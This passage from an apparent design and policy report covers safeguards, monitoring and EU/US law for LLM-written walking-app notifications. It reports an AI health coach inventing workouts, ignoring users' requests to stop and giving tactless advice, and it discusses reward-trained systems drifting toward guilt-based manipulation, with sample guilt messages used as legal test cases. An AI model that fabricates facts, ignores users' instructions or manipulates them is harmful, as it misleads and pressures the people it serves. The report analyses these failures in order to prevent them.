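These figures assume that reviewers catch every violation. If they catch only 80%, 600 apparently clean messages are compatible with a violation rate of about 0.6%, which gives each user a 31% chance of receiving at least one. Bloom's 600 examples measure how well a filter works. They can't be used to estimate how often the coach produces violations, because the researchers deliberately made half of them harmful.

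The messages also have to be independent, and messages to the same user are not. Suppose the overall rate is 0.5%, but every violation goes to the 5% of users who write about feeling anxious. Each of them would get about six violating messages in 60 days. A test with 600 messages to ten randomly chosen users would have a 60% chance of not including anyone from that group.

Counting whole series is therefore safer. After ten clean series, up to 26% of users could still receive a series with a violation, and after 40, up to 7% could. Bringing this below 1% takes about 300 clean series. Even then, the result applies only to users like those in the test, so the team should add series for anxious, ill and bereaved users and report their results separately. The count also restarts whenever the team changes the model, prompt or reward, because the earlier messages came from a different system.

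## Limiting messages, giving users control and monitoring harm

An app that passes every test before release can still send bad messages afterwards. If 600 test messages are all clean, a walking app with 10,000 users could still send about 50 bad ones a day. The team therefore needs to limit what the system can send, let users stop it, and plan how to notice harm.

### Complaints about Google's health coach

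Google's AI coach shows how such a system can go wrong even after careful testing. Google says the coach sends messages about sleep and readiness in the morning, about performance after workouts, and about the whole day in the evening. *How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) describes an evaluation of safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation, with over a million human annotations and more than 100,000 hours of work by generalists and specialists.

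In June 2026, the month after the launch, TechRadar's *Fitbit’s Gemini AI coach is giving users ‘unhinged’ fitness advice* collected several complaints from Reddit. When the coach asked one user why their walks were so slow, the user explained that their dog stops to sniff, and the coach later asked if they could ditch the dog to speed up. Another user reported the same suggestion about a toddler, and a third said the coach told them to rest every day. A TechRadar journalist found that it kept bringing up a minor cold.

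These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post, so they don't show how often the coach gives bad advice. They do show two kinds of failure that need different safeguards. The remark about the dog was bad advice the first time, but advice to rest is sensible on most days and became a problem when the coach kept repeating it.

### Limiting the data the LLM receives

The first safeguard is to restrict the data that reaches the LLM, because it can't use a neuroticism score or a note about a bereavement that it never receives. By contrast, Google says that anyone who turns on its coach gives it access to all the health and activity data in their account, which can include menstrual cycles, symptoms and medical records. Google needs separate consent to collect some of this data, but the coach can use any that Google has collected.

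A team can instead start from what a message needs. In the study of personality data, giving the LLM people's trait scores did not improve their ratings of individual messages, so withholding those scores probably costs little. Withholding notes costs more. The people whom Hofer and colleagues interviewed after the five-way field study liked messages that responded to their situation, and one wanted the system to remember more so that she would not have to repeat herself. For the walking app, a reasonable compromise would be:

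| Data | What the LLM gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recent steps, weather, Ines's goal | All of it | Most messages need it |
| Injuries and illnesses | A restriction, such as "no hills until 3 May" | The message has to respect the limit but needn't mention the diagnosis |
| Evening notes | Facts that Ines has approved, each with an end date | She may want help with some things and not others |
| Mood and personality scores | Nothing | They show where she is vulnerable |
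| Other users' messages | Nothing | They may contain private details |

The prompt that Hofer and colleagues print for their history version is ambiguous about the point in the last row. One line describes the past messages as the user's own, and another describes them as messages "sent to different users". This is probably a slip in the wording, but an app that gave the model other users' messages could pass details of one person's bereavement into another person's notification.

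End dates on stored information also keep an app from asking indefinitely about something a user mentioned once. *I've used Google Health for 2 months* (Bhatia, 2026) describes how the writer once asked Google's coach whether he could take two supplements together before bed. Almost every evening afterwards, the coach asked whether he was sticking to the routine. He found no way to see or correct what it remembered, and began taking his health questions to Google's general chatbot instead. Google does let users delete conversations, but they also need to see the conclusions the system has drawn from them. If the walking app stored "takes supplements at night" with a two-week end date, the questions would stop after two weeks unless the user confirmed the note.

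The team also has to remove any instruction to use the data it withholds, because an LLM told to respond to Ines's mood may guess it. In a preliminary test for *Sensed but Not Told*, a study of a chatbot with access to body-sensor data, judges assessed whether replies adapted to the user's emotions. They said yes in 15% of judgements when the chatbot had instructions to adapt but no sensor data, compared with 7% when it had neither the instructions nor the data.

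### Limiting techniques and topics

Restricting a learning system to a list of permitted techniques prevents it from using guilt to motivate users, but users walk somewhat less and the messages are less varied. To keep the messages varied, the app could start with several acceptable techniques and let users veto any they dislike.

Users should also be able to veto a kind of message easily for a few days at a time. One of Hofer and colleagues' interviewees, who called themselves very competitive, enjoyed comparisons with other people but said that "depending on my mood, this message could either be beneficial or detrimental". One person's comment is weak evidence, but comparison was also rated poorly in the field study.

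A list of banned techniques would not have caught the suggestion about the dog, because it contains no guilt, threat or comparison. The coach treated everything that slowed the walk as an obstacle to remove. The team also needs a list of topics to prevent this. The walking app could let messages suggest changes to the time, length or route of a walk, but never changes involving Ines's family, pets, medication or diet. This would occasionally rule out a good idea, such as asking a partner to look after the children for half an hour.

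### Checking facts before sending

Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026) reports that, in an early test, the coach described workouts that had never happened. After TechRadar's journalist left his Fitbit off for a day, the coach told him he had had "a full recovery day with minimal movement". The record of zero steps was accurate but reflected a lack of data.

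The walking app could check its messages in four steps:

1. Ordinary code calculates the facts, such as "walked on four of the last seven days", and leaves out any day when Ines hardly wore her tracker.
2. The LLM writes a message from this list and marks the fact behind each claim.
3. The code checks every number, and a second model looks for claims that aren't on the list.
4. If a message fails, the app sends an approved template instead.

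Any claim a message makes about other people needs to be based on a count from the app's records that includes those who have stopped using the app. Health claims should come from a fixed list that a clinician has approved, and shouldn't exaggerate the effect of one missed walk.

These checks can be strict, because a false alarm only means that Ines gets a template. If they wrongly reject 5% of good messages, she will get about three unnecessary templates in 60 days. Even the detector that was right 83% of the time would replace only about ten of her 60 messages. People prefer LLM messages to templates, so this is a real but tolerable loss.

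A true claim can still do harm. Google's app has a leaderboard that ranks users against friends and the wider community, so it could accurately tell someone who has been ill that she is near the bottom, which would be unkind. The limits on techniques have to cover true but harmful claims like this.

### Frequency caps and quiet hours

*Fitbit's new health coach is worse than my mom*, a review in Android Authority, describes using the coach during a week of sightseeing in Romania. The coach messaged the reviewer after nearly every walk, including one of 13 minutes. She soon learned to ignore it, and worried that she would miss an important message among the rest. A daily cap on messages would have prevented this.

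Evidence for any particular number of messages is weak. In the Kenyan trial, weekly texts helped and daily ones did not, but these were pill reminders written by people, not language models. PEARL never varied the number of messages. Preferences also differ. Bhatia liked the short notifications that Google's coach sent through the day because he could read them at a glance. The walking app could start with one message a day and let users choose fewer, or a few more up to a fixed maximum. That maximum has to cover everything the app sends, including reminders from other features.

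The app needs a cap on each topic, because a cap on the total number of messages would not have stopped the nightly question about supplements or the daily advice to rest. If Ines doesn't respond to a message about a topic, the app could avoid that topic for two weeks unless her safety depends on raising it.

Quiet hours stop messages at night and at times when the user can't act on them. They should follow the phone's current time zone, or a message meant for noon could arrive at four in the morning when the user is abroad. Both limits will block some well-timed prompts. The app should delete blocked messages rather than hold them until the next morning, when they may be out of date.

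### Pausing, muting and switching off

When a user tells the system to stop, it should stop, without relying on the LLM to remember the request. The Android Authority reviewer replied to the coach, explaining her bad nights and busy days. It seemed to understand, but after a few more walks or poor nights it went back to nagging. Android Authority's *Google reveals massive list of fixes and new features* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 Google promised fewer comments on brief walks and better recall of instructions such as "Stop mentioning…". A later PhoneArena report described users who had voted advice down or asked the coach to stop, without effect.

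Before August, Google let users turn off the coach completely or turn off just its notifications, but neither setting helped people who wanted to ask it questions without reading its commentary. In August, a new version let users hide the coach from the app's opening screen and still consult it elsewhere (TechRadar, *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach*, 2026). Some users couldn't find the setting at first, even after updating. An October update changed the coach's memory and customisation, but at the end of November Stinson still found dissatisfied users (*Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike*, 2026).

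The sequence suggests that, before launch, a team should build several ways for users to limit or stop messages. In the walking app, each message could have a menu with four choices: never mention this subject, pause for a week, send plain reminders only, or switch messages off. Ordinary code would apply the user's choice before the LLM runs. None of the choices should remove the step counter or the user's history, because a person who has to give up useful features to avoid messages doesn't have a free choice.

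If users can switch off messages, some will switch off ones that were helping them. When a pause ends, the app may ask once whether to resume. It should not describe what Ines has lost in the meantime.

### What disclosure does

*Sensed but Not Told*, published in November 2026, gives some reason to doubt that telling people how a system works, a common answer to worries about manipulation, is enough. The 24 participants each wore a virtual reality headset and held four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against opinions they had chosen themselves. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size at every turn, and instructions to infer their state of mind and adapt its tone. The researchers told participants about this only after the second conversation.

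Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the sensor data and 2.33 when it did not, a difference of 1.42 points (95% interval 0.66 to 2.17). Afterwards the difference was 0.33 points (−0.11 to 0.78). Across the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensor data and 12 of 46 without, and the average shift was 0.57 points larger with the data. There was no clear evidence that this effect on opinions shrank after the disclosure. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a reduction, but disclosure may have lowered people's ratings of the chatbot without making them harder to persuade.

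Disclosure always came halfway through, so later ratings may have been lower because people had tired of the chatbot. But the ratings dropped suddenly after the second conversation instead of declining steadily, which fits disclosure better than tiredness. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to make the disclosure to some people at the start and never to others.

The study also does not show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. The chatbot always received the sensor data and the instructions to adapt together, and no participant used a version with the same instructions but false data. With the sensors on, the chatbot asked questions in 68% of its replies instead of 92%, so people may have responded to a more assertive style. One participant knew about the sensors by then but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Fitness apps have good reasons to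 hold heart-rate data, but a sentence in the privacy policy saying so wouldn't tell users how a chatbot was using the data either.

Telling people how messages were produced can also change what they think of them. Hofer and colleagues asked nine participants in the five-way field study to rank ten messages they had received, two from each method. The researchers then explained how the system had produced each message and asked the participants to rank them again.

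| Method | Average rank before | Average rank after |
|---|---|---|
| LLM with message history | 2.74 | 2.57 |
| LLM alone | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Bandit and LLM | 3.84 | 4.02 |
| Templates chosen by a bandit | 7.23 | 6.64 |
| Random templates | 7.11 | 6.72 |

A lower number means that people liked the messages more. The average rank of messages from the LLM working alone worsened by 0.63 places, and that of the bandit's templates improved by about 0.6, although the wording had not changed. One participant said they would trust "the learning system" more than "just normal AI". People still preferred every kind of LLM message to either kind of template. With nine people and widely scattered ranks, these shifts could be chance. The averages are also too low for complete rankings from 1 to 10, which would average 5.5, so some rankings were probably incomplete. Still, the result is a reason for care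 when writing notices, because a line such as "Our advanced AI learns what works for you" may raise people's opinion of the messages without helping them judge what the messages say.

The interviews also show what people may reveal if they misunderstand who reads their entries. Participants wrote about things they would not have told their friends. One felt comfortable because "it is not an actual person", so nobody would judge them and they could ignore the advice without offending anyone. Longer entries also brought fuller replies, since one participant who wrote about four different things found that the LLM responded to each. The nine interviewees had stayed to the end and volunteered to talk, so they were probably more at ease with the system than those who left.

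People who confide on these grounds are relying on no human reading their words. In Google's case, this is mostly true. Reviewers see a conversation only if the user sends feedback about it or agrees to take part in research, and they may then see related health data too. Someone who reports a tactless reply about a bereavement could therefore send the whole exchange to a stranger. A useful notice has to say so at the moment when it matters. Beside the box for evening notes, the walking app could display this:

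> An AI system writes your daily message using your steps, your goal and the weather. It uses your notes only if you allow it, and never uses your mood scores. It tries different kinds of message and sends more of those that get people walking. Our staff check a small sample of messages, without names, and can see the data used to write them. Here you can see, correct or delete what the app remembers, or pause your messages.

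Each message should also have a "Why this?" link that gives the actual reason, for example "You walked less this week than last, and you asked for a reminder when that happens." The app should generate this reason from its log, not ask the LLM to explain the message. To test the notice, the team can ask 50 new users a week later what the app uses and who can read their notes. If most answer incorrectly, the notice has failed, even if they all tapped "I agree". False or frightening messages are still unacceptable when everyone understands the notice.

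### Users whom ordinary encouragement can harm

One template in the field study includes the sentence "Skipping your 30-minute walk today increases your risk of weight gain". Most people would find this mildly annoying, but for someone with an eating disorder, it could reinforce a belief that is making them ill. Someone who exercises compulsively may treat praise for a third long walk as permission for a fourth.

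Documented harm of this kind comes mainly from chatbots. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down its chatbot, Tessa, after users said it had given them weight-loss advice. Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026), in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, warn that advice from AI chatbots could make eating disorders worse. In both cases, people had started the conversation, whereas a notification reaches people who did not ask for anything that day and may arrive when they are trying not to think about exercise.

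A learning system makes this more dangerous. PEARL's reward rises with every extra step, without limit. If Ines went from 5,200 steps a day to 26,000, a system with that reward would score the change very highly and favour the messages it had sent her.

Many of these users will never mention their illness to a walking app, so the team can't rely on finding them. The safest limits apply to everyone. The app should never mention weight, calories or food, and should stop praising increases once a user has passed her goal. Users lose little from this, though some walk to lose weight and would have liked the encouragement.

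The app can ask users about illness and injury. Google limits its coach to adults and tells them not to use it for a serious disease or to judge whether an exercise is safe when they are in pain. Its help page also gives "I've injured my foot" as an example of what to tell the coach when adjusting a plan. Both instructions are reasonable, but they rely on the user to remember the limits. An app that sends unprompted messages should enforce them itself. If Ines writes that her knee hurts, the app should stop suggesting walks until she says it is better. But it should not bring up the knee every day, the way Google's coach did with the journalist's cold.

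The clearest case of bereavement comes from Hofer and colleagues' interviews. A participant wrote to the system about the death of a close relative and felt ignored when it sent a generic reply. A cheerful suggestion to walk would probably have been worse. In this situation, a fixed text is better than condolences written by an LLM, for example: "We're sorry about your father. Your reminders are off for two weeks, and you can turn them back on whenever you like." Users can restart the reminders early because some grieving people find that walking helps.

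Some notes need a human response. If Ines wrote that she wanted to hurt herself, or that she had eaten nothing for three days, a pause would not be enough. Google says that software scans conversations with its coach for safety risks but that people do not normally read them. This protects privacy, but it makes a human unlikely to notice a user in trouble. The walking app could immediately stop all prompts and show a text, written by clinicians, with local sources of help. It could then offer to pass the note to a trained member of staff, and would do so without Ines's agreement only in emergencies that the notice had explained beforehand.

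This service takes a lot of staff time. If 3,000 people write a note each day and the software flags 1% of the notes, there are 30 to review. If everyone agrees to a human review and each takes ten minutes, that is five hours of skilled work every day, including weekends, and many cases will be false alarms. A team without the resources to respond should not ask people every evening how they feel. Knowing that staff might read a note may also stop people from writing honestly.

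### A monitoring plan for the walking app

Suppose the walking app has 10,000 users who receive daily messages and a group of 1,000 who never do. The thresholds below are starting points, to adjust after the first few months. Some apply to one person and take effect automatically:

| Signal from one user | What the app does |
|---|---|
| Reports an illness, an injury or a death | Stops prompts until she chooses to resume |
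| Walks more than twice her usual amount for five days | Stops encouragement and asks, in fixed wording, if she wants messages to continue |
| Links walking to food, weight or punishment in a note | Stops encouragement and shows sources of help |
| Weekly mood average falls by a full point | Sends only plain reminders for two weeks |
| Leaves ten messages in a row unopened | Cuts back to one a week and asks once if she wants any |

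Many of these pauses will be unnecessary. For instance, a walking holiday would trigger the limit on steps. But the user loses only a few days of encouragement and can restart the messages with one tap.

Other signs of harm appear only in data from many users. The team needs to decide in advance which results will make it act, since a bad result is easy to explain away after it appears.

| Signal across users | Threshold | Action |
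|---|---|---|
| Serious violation, such as urging someone to walk on an injury | One confirmed case | Approved templates for everyone until the team finds the cause |
| Other violations in 300 messages picked at random each week | Two | The same |
| Opt-outs in any group of 500 users | 16 in a week | Approved templates for that group |
| Monthly mood, compared with people who get no messages | 0.1 points lower | Outside review of the whole system |
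| One technique's share of messages in any group | Double its share at launch | Reviewers read ten users' full series |

One reviewer can read 300 messages and check the data behind them in less than two hours. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, a weekly sample of this size will contain two or more violations in about 4% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 1%, it will contain two or more in 80% of weeks. By the time the sample shows the rise, the app will have sent some 700 bad messages, so sampling can't replace the checks on individual messages.

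The team has to monitor opt-outs by subgroup because the total can hide a sharp rise in a small group. In the earlier example, 0.2% of people switched messages off after each plain message and 1% after each guilt message. Suppose the system starts sending guilt messages only to 500 anxious users. Opt-outs in that group rise from about 7 a week to 35, far above the threshold of 16, which a normal week would reach only about once in eight years. Across all 10,000 users, opt-outs rise from about 140 to 168. A threshold for the total that produced equally few false alarms would be about 175, and opt-outs would stay below it in roughly seven weeks out of ten.

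The groups should cover people with low mood at sign-up, high neuroticism scores, a recent illness or injury, or very low or very high step counts, as well as each age band and language. The monitoring team needs mood and personality scores to form these groups. The LLM should not receive those scores, so the team has to store them separately and ask users to consent to this use. With 20 groups, chance alone will set off an opt-out alarm about once every 20 weeks. This is acceptable when a false alarm results in a few days of template messages.

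Mood is harder to monitor. If people's monthly averages typically differ by 0.8 points, a gap of 0.1 between all messaged users and the no-message group would be very unlikely to arise by chance. In a smaller group, with 500 messaged users and 50 who get no messages, the gap would have to be about 0.3 to be distinguishable from chance. The team could put more people from vulnerable groups in the no-message group, or collect ratings for longer before drawing a conclusion. It should also compare the share of people who stop rating their mood with and without messages, because those who feel worst may be the first to stop.

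These measures all depend on a record of what the system did. *Sensed but Not Told* recommends logging which signals a system had, when it passed them to the model, and which instructions to adapt were active. The walking app should also log the prompt version, the technique, the result of each check and any template it sent in place of the model's message. If a user then complains that the app told her to ditch her dog, the team can find out why and search for other users who received similar messages.

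The power to pause messages should belong to someone whose pay doesn't depend on how many people open them. After a pause, the team should repeat the tests it ran before release, then send the corrected version to 500 users for a week. If the results stay below the same thresholds, the team can release it to everyone else.

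## Checking the law

A message can be manipulative in the philosophers' sense and still be legal, and an honest app can break the law. Regulators and courts ask narrower questions, such as whether a message seriously harmed someone or misled them into paying. The answers depend on what the app does, so a compliance reviewer might compare three versions of the walking app:

- The walking version encourages generally healthy adults like Ines to walk more.
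- The heart version is for people with heart disease. It uses their diagnosis, symptoms and pulse to tell them how far and how fast to walk.
- The subscription version uses guilt to sell. Shortly before a free trial ends, it writes: "You've given up on yourself before. Don't do it again on Friday."

The table shows whether each rule probably catches each version, as the law stood in early December 2026.

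| Rule | Walking version | Heart version | Subscription version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful AI manipulation | No, unless it pushes people into dangerous exercise | Same test, but serious harm is likelier | Uncertain: the harm may be too small |
| EU duty to disclose AI | Yes if it chats; uncertain if it only sends notifications | Same | Same |
| EU data protection | Yes | Yes, for nearly all its data | Yes, and selling needs its own legal basis |
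| EU consumer law | Only if messages mislead or pressure people about the service | Same | Yes, if the pressure is strong enough or a claim is false |
| Medical device law | No | Yes in the EU; in the US it depends on the advice | No |
| US consumer protection law | False or unsupported claims | Same | False claims and hidden terms; guilt alone is uncertain |
| State companion-chatbot laws | Probably not without a chat function | Same | Same |

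### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets the article, but they do not bind the courts.

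Article 5(1)(a) applies to companies that sell an AI system and to those that use one. It bans a system only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
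3. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The condition on technique is fairly easy to meet. The European Commission counts highly persuasive messages based on someone's personal data as a possible example. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, and the Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques because these earn a reward in training. A company whose bandit algorithm came to favour guilt-inducing messages therefore can't defend itself by showing that no employee chose them. It has a better defence if the behaviour was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions. Using guilt openly doesn't help the company much either, since the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist.

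An invented claim about other users could count as deception. The European Commission is lenient about accidental falsehoods from language models if the company has warned users and built in safeguards, but it may not be for systems used in sensitive areas such as health. The heart version is clearly a health system, and the walking version arguably is too.

Distortion is harder to prove. Suppose 30% of trial users subscribe without the guilt message and 45% with it. The message would have changed the decision of about 15 people in every 100, but an honest reminder might have done the same. A regulator would also have to show that guilt impaired users' judgement. It would normally consider the average member of the group the app targets, although the European Commission allows it to consider individuals where messages are highly personalised.

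Most walking apps will not meet the condition of significant harm. In a closely related example from the European Commission, a well-being chatbot that gets users to exercise excessively without rest or water falls under the ban if some of them are likely to suffer something like a heart attack, even though the company meant to keep them healthy. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is not banned, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

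So the ban largely doesn't cover process harm. Akbulut and colleagues also observe that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A made-up claim about other users that gets Ines out for a pleasant walk probably doesn't break Article 5. The same claim in the heart version could break it by persuading someone with chest pain to keep going. In the subscription version, an unwanted fee of €10 a month would rarely be significant harm by itself. The harm might be significant if the user were deep in debt, or if the messages made a depressed user worse.

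Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Under this provision, a regulator does not have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, but it must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm. The list leaves out many vulnerabilities that an app used daily could detect, such as high neuroticism. The European Commission also excludes loneliness, because anyone can experience it. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count. Heart disease or an anxiety disorder could count as a disability if it is a long-term impairment that hinders someone's participation in society. Exploiting a weakness outside the list can still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

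These rules also affect how the team tests the app. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so the team may try guilt messages on simulated users. But the European Commission says this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A company can't rely on the exemption if it sends guilt messages to randomly chosen paying customers to see how many renew.

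### Whether many small harms add up

A single notification almost never causes significant harm, but a regulator is probably allowed to add up the effects of 60 sent to the same person. Article 5 applies to a system and its techniques, not to individual messages. The European Commission notes that psychological harm can build up over time without being obvious at first, and it lists the cumulative effects of several actions among the factors that make harm severe. It also treats short-lived, reversible effects as less significant "unless they occur frequently". If two months of guilt messages left Ines with depression or a compulsion to exercise, the company could not defend itself by pointing out that each message was trivial.

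It is more doubtful whether the ban covers small harms added up across many people. Akbulut and colleagues warn that low-level harm to individuals can amount to large-scale harm to society. The Act mentions harm to groups, and the European Commission considers the number of people affected. But it also requires the effects on individuals to be "always material and significant in each case". If 10,000 users each felt slightly worse, the app would probably fall outside the ban.

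An average can hide the difference between these cases. Suppose users who get messages have an average mood score 0.1 points lower than those who don't. This could mean that everyone feels very slightly worse, or that 1,000 of the 10,000 users have dropped by a full point. The second is much closer to what the Act prohibits. A team that finds such a gap needs to look at how the drop is distributed before deciding it is too small to matter.

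Causation is also difficult to establish. The European Commission requires a plausible link between the technique and the harm, and excludes harm from outside events that the company could not reasonably foresee. Ines, for example, might have become depressed because her father died. A randomised control group that received no messages would provide the best evidence, whether for or against the company.

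### Telling people that AI is involved

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that Article 50 of the AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A chat function clearly counts as direct interaction. It is less clear whether a one-way notification does, though an app that reads Ines's note in the evening and answers it the next day is close to holding a conversation. It is sensible to tell all users, since this takes only one sentence.

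Article 50(2) also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable for this and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once (Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026)). The Slovenian regulator stresses that the extra time did not apply to the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*).

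Both duties now apply to all three versions if the system is covered by them. The marking duty may fall on the supplier of the language model, the app company or both, so their contract should specify who does the marking. Short notifications are also technically awkward to mark, because they leave little room for a hidden statistical pattern in the wording. The app could attach the mark as metadata instead.

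If the app infers emotions from biometric data, such as a pulse reading from a watch, users must also be told about this. The system may then count as high-risk, which brings much heavier obligations. Guessing Ines's mood from her written notes is not emotion recognition under the Act, because such text is not biometric data, but data-protection law still applies to the guess.

### Health data and profiling

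The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all three versions. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies, and for a commercial app the usual exception is explicit consent. Ines's notes about her knee are health data, and so is nearly everything the heart version collects. A step count alone may not be, but it can become health data once the app combines it with other information to draw conclusions about her health. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the category broadly, so it is safest for a team to treat the whole record as health data.

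Consent also has to be specific. If Ines agrees to let the app use her notes to choose suitable walks, she has not agreed to let it use them to sell her a subscription. The subscription version would need separate explicit consent to mention a bereavement or a bad week in a sales message, and it could not require that consent for walking advice that doesn't depend on it.

Profiling means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as health, interests or behaviour. An app that predicts which messages will influence Ines is profiling her. This is legal if the company has a proper legal basis, but she may object at any time to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. The GDPR has stricter rules for decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An ordinary walking prompt has no such effect. Exercise advice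 for someone with heart failure might, but the law is unclear on this.

The GDPR will normally also require a company that handles health data on this scale to carry out a data-protection impact assessment before launch. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that complying with the GDPR can help show that a system respects the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

The data rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed a broader Digital Omnibus, separate from the one on AI that is already law. On 23 November 2026, Duball still described it as a proposal in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*.

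### Guilt as a sales technique

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the EU law most likely to apply to the subscription version. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have taken. Unlike the AI Act, it does not require significant harm, so an unwanted €10 subscription can be enough. Regulators do not have to prove that the practice changed anyone's decision, and a company can break the rules even with accurate information if it presents that information in a misleading way.

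Some messages are easy to judge. The directive bans outright any false claim that an offer will end very soon, so "Half price until midnight" is illegal if the same offer returns tomorrow. If a company knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement, the directive treats that as a sign of aggression. If Ines has written that her father died, a message saying "He would have wanted you to keep going. Subscribe today" is very hard to defend.

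"You've given up on yourself before" is a less certain case. To count as aggressive, the message must significantly limit Ines's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence requires the company to exploit a position of power over her. One such message probably does not do that, but daily messages based on months of private notes might, because the company then knows much about what she finds hard to resist.

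The directive concerns dealings between traders and consumers, so it doesn't necessarily cover a message that makes someone feel guilty about a missed walk. But continuing to use a service can also be a commercial decision, so a message that makes Ines afraid to leave the app could break the rules even if it doesn't mention money.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the directive and apply directly in every member state. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the act would state expressly that continuing to use a service is a decision the law protects. The act would also recognise that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability, which fits a grieving or recently unemployed user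 much better than the AI Act's list does.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the proposal article by article. Several parts would affect the subscription version:

- Article 10 would prohibit any trader's online interface from being likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with a blacklist of designs that are always unfair.
- Article 12 would prohibit advertising targeted through profiling that uses health data.
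- The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements.

The EU blacklist could apply directly to notifications. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports that a draft of the list included fake notifications and free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that users would also be able to turn off addictive features.

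In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog). An advertisement aimed at Ines because her walking times suggest loneliness might therefore fall outside Article 12, though the general ban on manipulation could still apply.

None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final act enters into force. The directive applies until then.

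### When the app becomes a medical device

In both the EU and the United States, whether an app counts as a medical device depends mainly on the use the company intends for it, which regulators judge from its design and marketing as well as its disclaimers. A company whose app asks users about heart diagnoses and adjusts their exercise accordingly can't avoid device law by stating that the app is not medical.

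The EU's Medical Device Regulation excludes software for lifestyle and well-being, so it doesn't cover the walking and subscription versions. It probably does cover the heart version, which gives patients information for managing a disease. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs assessment by an outside body before it is sold. An AI system that needs this assessment is also high-risk under the AI Act, although the Omnibus has postponed the obligations for such systems.

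In the United States, federal law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. Under its guidance *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also does not enforce device rules against low-risk products that link a healthy habit to a lower risk of a chronic disease, if that link is well accepted. The walking version may therefore tell Ines that regular walking can help reduce the risk of high blood pressure, but it should not claim to treat the condition.

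The heart version has more room in the United States than in the EU. A separate FDA policy on device software covers apps that coach people with cardiovascular disease to exercise and stay fit through simple prompts. The agency generally does not enforce device requirements against these, as long as they don't suggest specific treatment. Three messages show where the uncertainty lies:

| Message to a heart patient | Likely position in the United States |
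|---|---|
| "Your care team suggested 20 minutes today. Ready to go?" | Simple coaching, which the FDA generally leaves alone |
| "You slept badly, so a shorter walk may suit you today." | Uncertain |
| "Your pulse was high yesterday. Stay below 110 and stop after ten minutes." | Probably a device that needs FDA review |

This line is hard to maintain with an LLM, because the model could write all three in the same week. The company would have to restrict the model to repeating limits set by the patient's clinicians, and check each message for new limits. The company can't use the exemption for software that supports clinical decisions, because that applies only to tools for health professionals.

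### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The message "Most people who joined when you did are still meeting their goal" could be deceptive if it is false and helps persuade Ines to keep paying. In all three versions, health claims also need sound scientific evidence.

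Unfairness has a different test. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so 100,000 unwanted payments of $10 count as an injury of $1 million. In this respect, American law is broader than the EU's ban on AI manipulation. But under the same statement, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Messages that use guilt are therefore hard to challenge as unfair if they only make users miserable, or if they sell a subscription that users could easily have declined.

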